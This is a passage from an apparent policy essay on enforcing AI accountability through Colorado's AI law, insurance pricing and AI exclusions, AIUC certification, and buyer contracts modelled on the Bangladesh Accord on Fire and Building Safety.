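Colorado has budgeted little money to enforce its AI law. Violations can cost up to $20,000 each, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, but the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take less than half of one employee's time. Companies also get 60 days to correct most violations, though the attorney general can skip this step for those that break the law knowingly or repeatedly. From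 January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many cases the office filed and how many companies missed the correction deadline, which will let researchers calculate how often the law has consequences.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a framework defence makes companies behave better. Ohio has offered such a defence since 2018 to businesses that suffer data breaches, so a study is possible in principle.

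### What insurers can do

An insurer can charge more for a risky system without proving that its owner broke a rule. Suppose a retailer's chatbot has a 2% chance each year of causing a $1 million claim. The expected loss is $20,000, and the premium has to cover that plus the insurer's costs and profit. If better testing halves the chance, the expected loss falls by $10,000. An insurer that trusts the tests could take that much off the premium, and the retailer would gain from any testing that cost less than the discount. The insurer also has a reason to check the tests, because it loses money if it underestimates the risk.

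AIUC, which publishes the AIUC-1 standard for agents, is trying to build a business that combines standards, independent audits and insurance priced according to how safe the agent is (Fortune, 2025). The start-up claims to cover losses of up to $50 million with the backing of established insurers, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification* reports that ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, was the first company to obtain a policy backed by the certificate. AIUC's incentive to be strict depends on who pays the claims. If other insurers bear most of the losses while AIUC earns fees from companies that want certificates, its incentives will be closer to those of an ordinary certifier.

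Larger insurers have been moving to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. In July 2025, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording in the United States, published exclusions for generative AI. It is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 42001. The broadest exclusion removes cover for injury, property damage and harms such as libel when they arise from generative AI. By April 2026, W.R. Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed to use these exclusions or their own versions, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026).

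Trades Coverage, an insurance seller, counted 4,078 filings for AI exclusions in state records up to the end of July, with 2,369 already in force. There had been none a year earlier (Rosanes, 2026, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*). A filing allows an insurer to use an exclusion in one state, so these figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. A lawyer quoted in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) expects insurers to adopt the exclusions rapidly but thinks some will charge extra for the risk instead.

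A blanket exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies. A builder who used AI for a single cost estimate could lose cover for a later claim connected with that estimate, no matter how well the builder had tested the tool. The exclusions also have little to do with hiring software, because discrimination claims usually fall under a separate policy for employment disputes, and software that scores applicants may not be generative AI.

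The longer history of cyber insurance suggests modest expectations. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (2019), by Sasha Romanosky and colleagues, examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing rules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. Insurers asked customers about security, but their pricing methods varied widely, and some relied mostly on a company's size and industry, so a careful company would save little with them. Jamie MacColl and colleagues at RUSI, a British defence think tank, concluded in *Cyber Insurance and the Cyber Security Challenge* (2021) that insurance had done less to improve security than policymakers had hoped.

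After a wave of ransomware claims around 2020, many insurers began to require basic protections such as a second step at login. By then they had paid enough claims to know which protections mattered. They have far fewer AI claims to learn from, and AI systems change quickly. Thousands of deployers use the same few models, so one bad update could produce thousands of claims at once, which is the kind of risk insurers most dislike.

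When an AI agent makes a mistake, the companies involved may have to argue about whose insurance policy applies. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the business using the agent blames its developer, and the developer replies that the business set the agent up wrongly.

### Buyers with a contract

A customer can enforce a contract without a regulator. A retailer renting a refund chatbot could require that the chatbot invent refund terms in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, as measured each month by a tester the retailer chooses. The vendor would have to give notice before changing the model. Missing the target would almost automatically trigger a refund of part of that month's fee, and the vendor would lose the contract after three such months.

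Large buyers are best placed to get such terms, while a small shop usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) reports that buyers are beginning to make AI governance a contractual duty and that insurers and investors ask for evidence of assurance. techUK, a technology industry group, gives no figures. Colorado's new law will help buyers of decision-making software a little, because developers must tell them about important updates. It also voids any contract term that makes one side pay for the other's unlawful discrimination, so a vendor can't use its standard contract to pass that cost to the buyer.

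The best-known example of buyers binding themselves to act comes from the clothing industry. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, many of them making clothes for Western brands. Auditors had visited two of the building's factories under a voluntary code that European retailers used, but their audits did not cover the building's structure. In 2012 a fire killed more than 250 people at a factory in Karachi that had received a respected certificate for working conditions about three weeks earlier.

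Within weeks of the collapse, brands and trade unions began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which eventually covered more than 1,600 factories. The brands paid for it according to how much they bought, and the Accord chose the engineers who inspected the factories. It published each factory's faults and repair plan. If a factory refused to make repairs after several warnings, every brand in the scheme had to stop buying from it. The brands also had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs.

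The agreement bound the brands too. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the result. They brought two cases, and both brands settled, one for $2.3 million.

The first inspections, of about 1,100 factories, found more than 80,000 faults, such as locked exits and overloaded floors. By the time the original agreement expired in 2018, factories had corrected about 85% of the faults from their first inspections, by the Accord's own count. Many repairs finished long after their deadlines. The Accord added boilers to its inspections only after one exploded at a covered factory in 2017 and killed more than ten people.

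A repair rate doesn't show what would have happened without the Accord. *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers* (Laurent Bossavie, Yoonyoung Cho and Rachel Heath, 2023) compared garment workers with workers in other Bangladeshi factories and found that garment workers' conditions improved by about 0.8 standard deviations more after the collapse. The government and other groups of brands were making changes in the same years, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the Accord.

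A randomised trial gives clearer evidence on pressure from buyers, though it involved a rival scheme set up by North American brands. For *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (2024), Laura Boudreau worked with 29 companies and 84 of their suppliers. The companies enforced a Bangladeshi law on workplace safety committees at a randomly chosen group of factories first and at the others later. The first group complied with the law more fully, and measures of safety improved slightly, with no sign that the factories became less productive.

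Employers and an organisation that represents job applicants could sign a similar agreement for hiring software. The employers would jointly pay for audits, publish the results and stop renting any product whose vendor refused to fix a serious fault. The applicants' organisation would need the right to take an employer to arbitration, as the unions could under the Accord.

Customers would find it harder to discipline the largest AI developers by taking their business elsewhere. A clothing brand could move its orders to one of thousands of other factories, but a retailer has only a few leading models to choose from, and the developer would lose very little revenue if it left. Governments have more bargaining power. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with the strictest terms for uses such as health and defence, and require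 the largest developers to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI. A government could also insist on publishing the audit results, which a private customer seldom has a reason to do.
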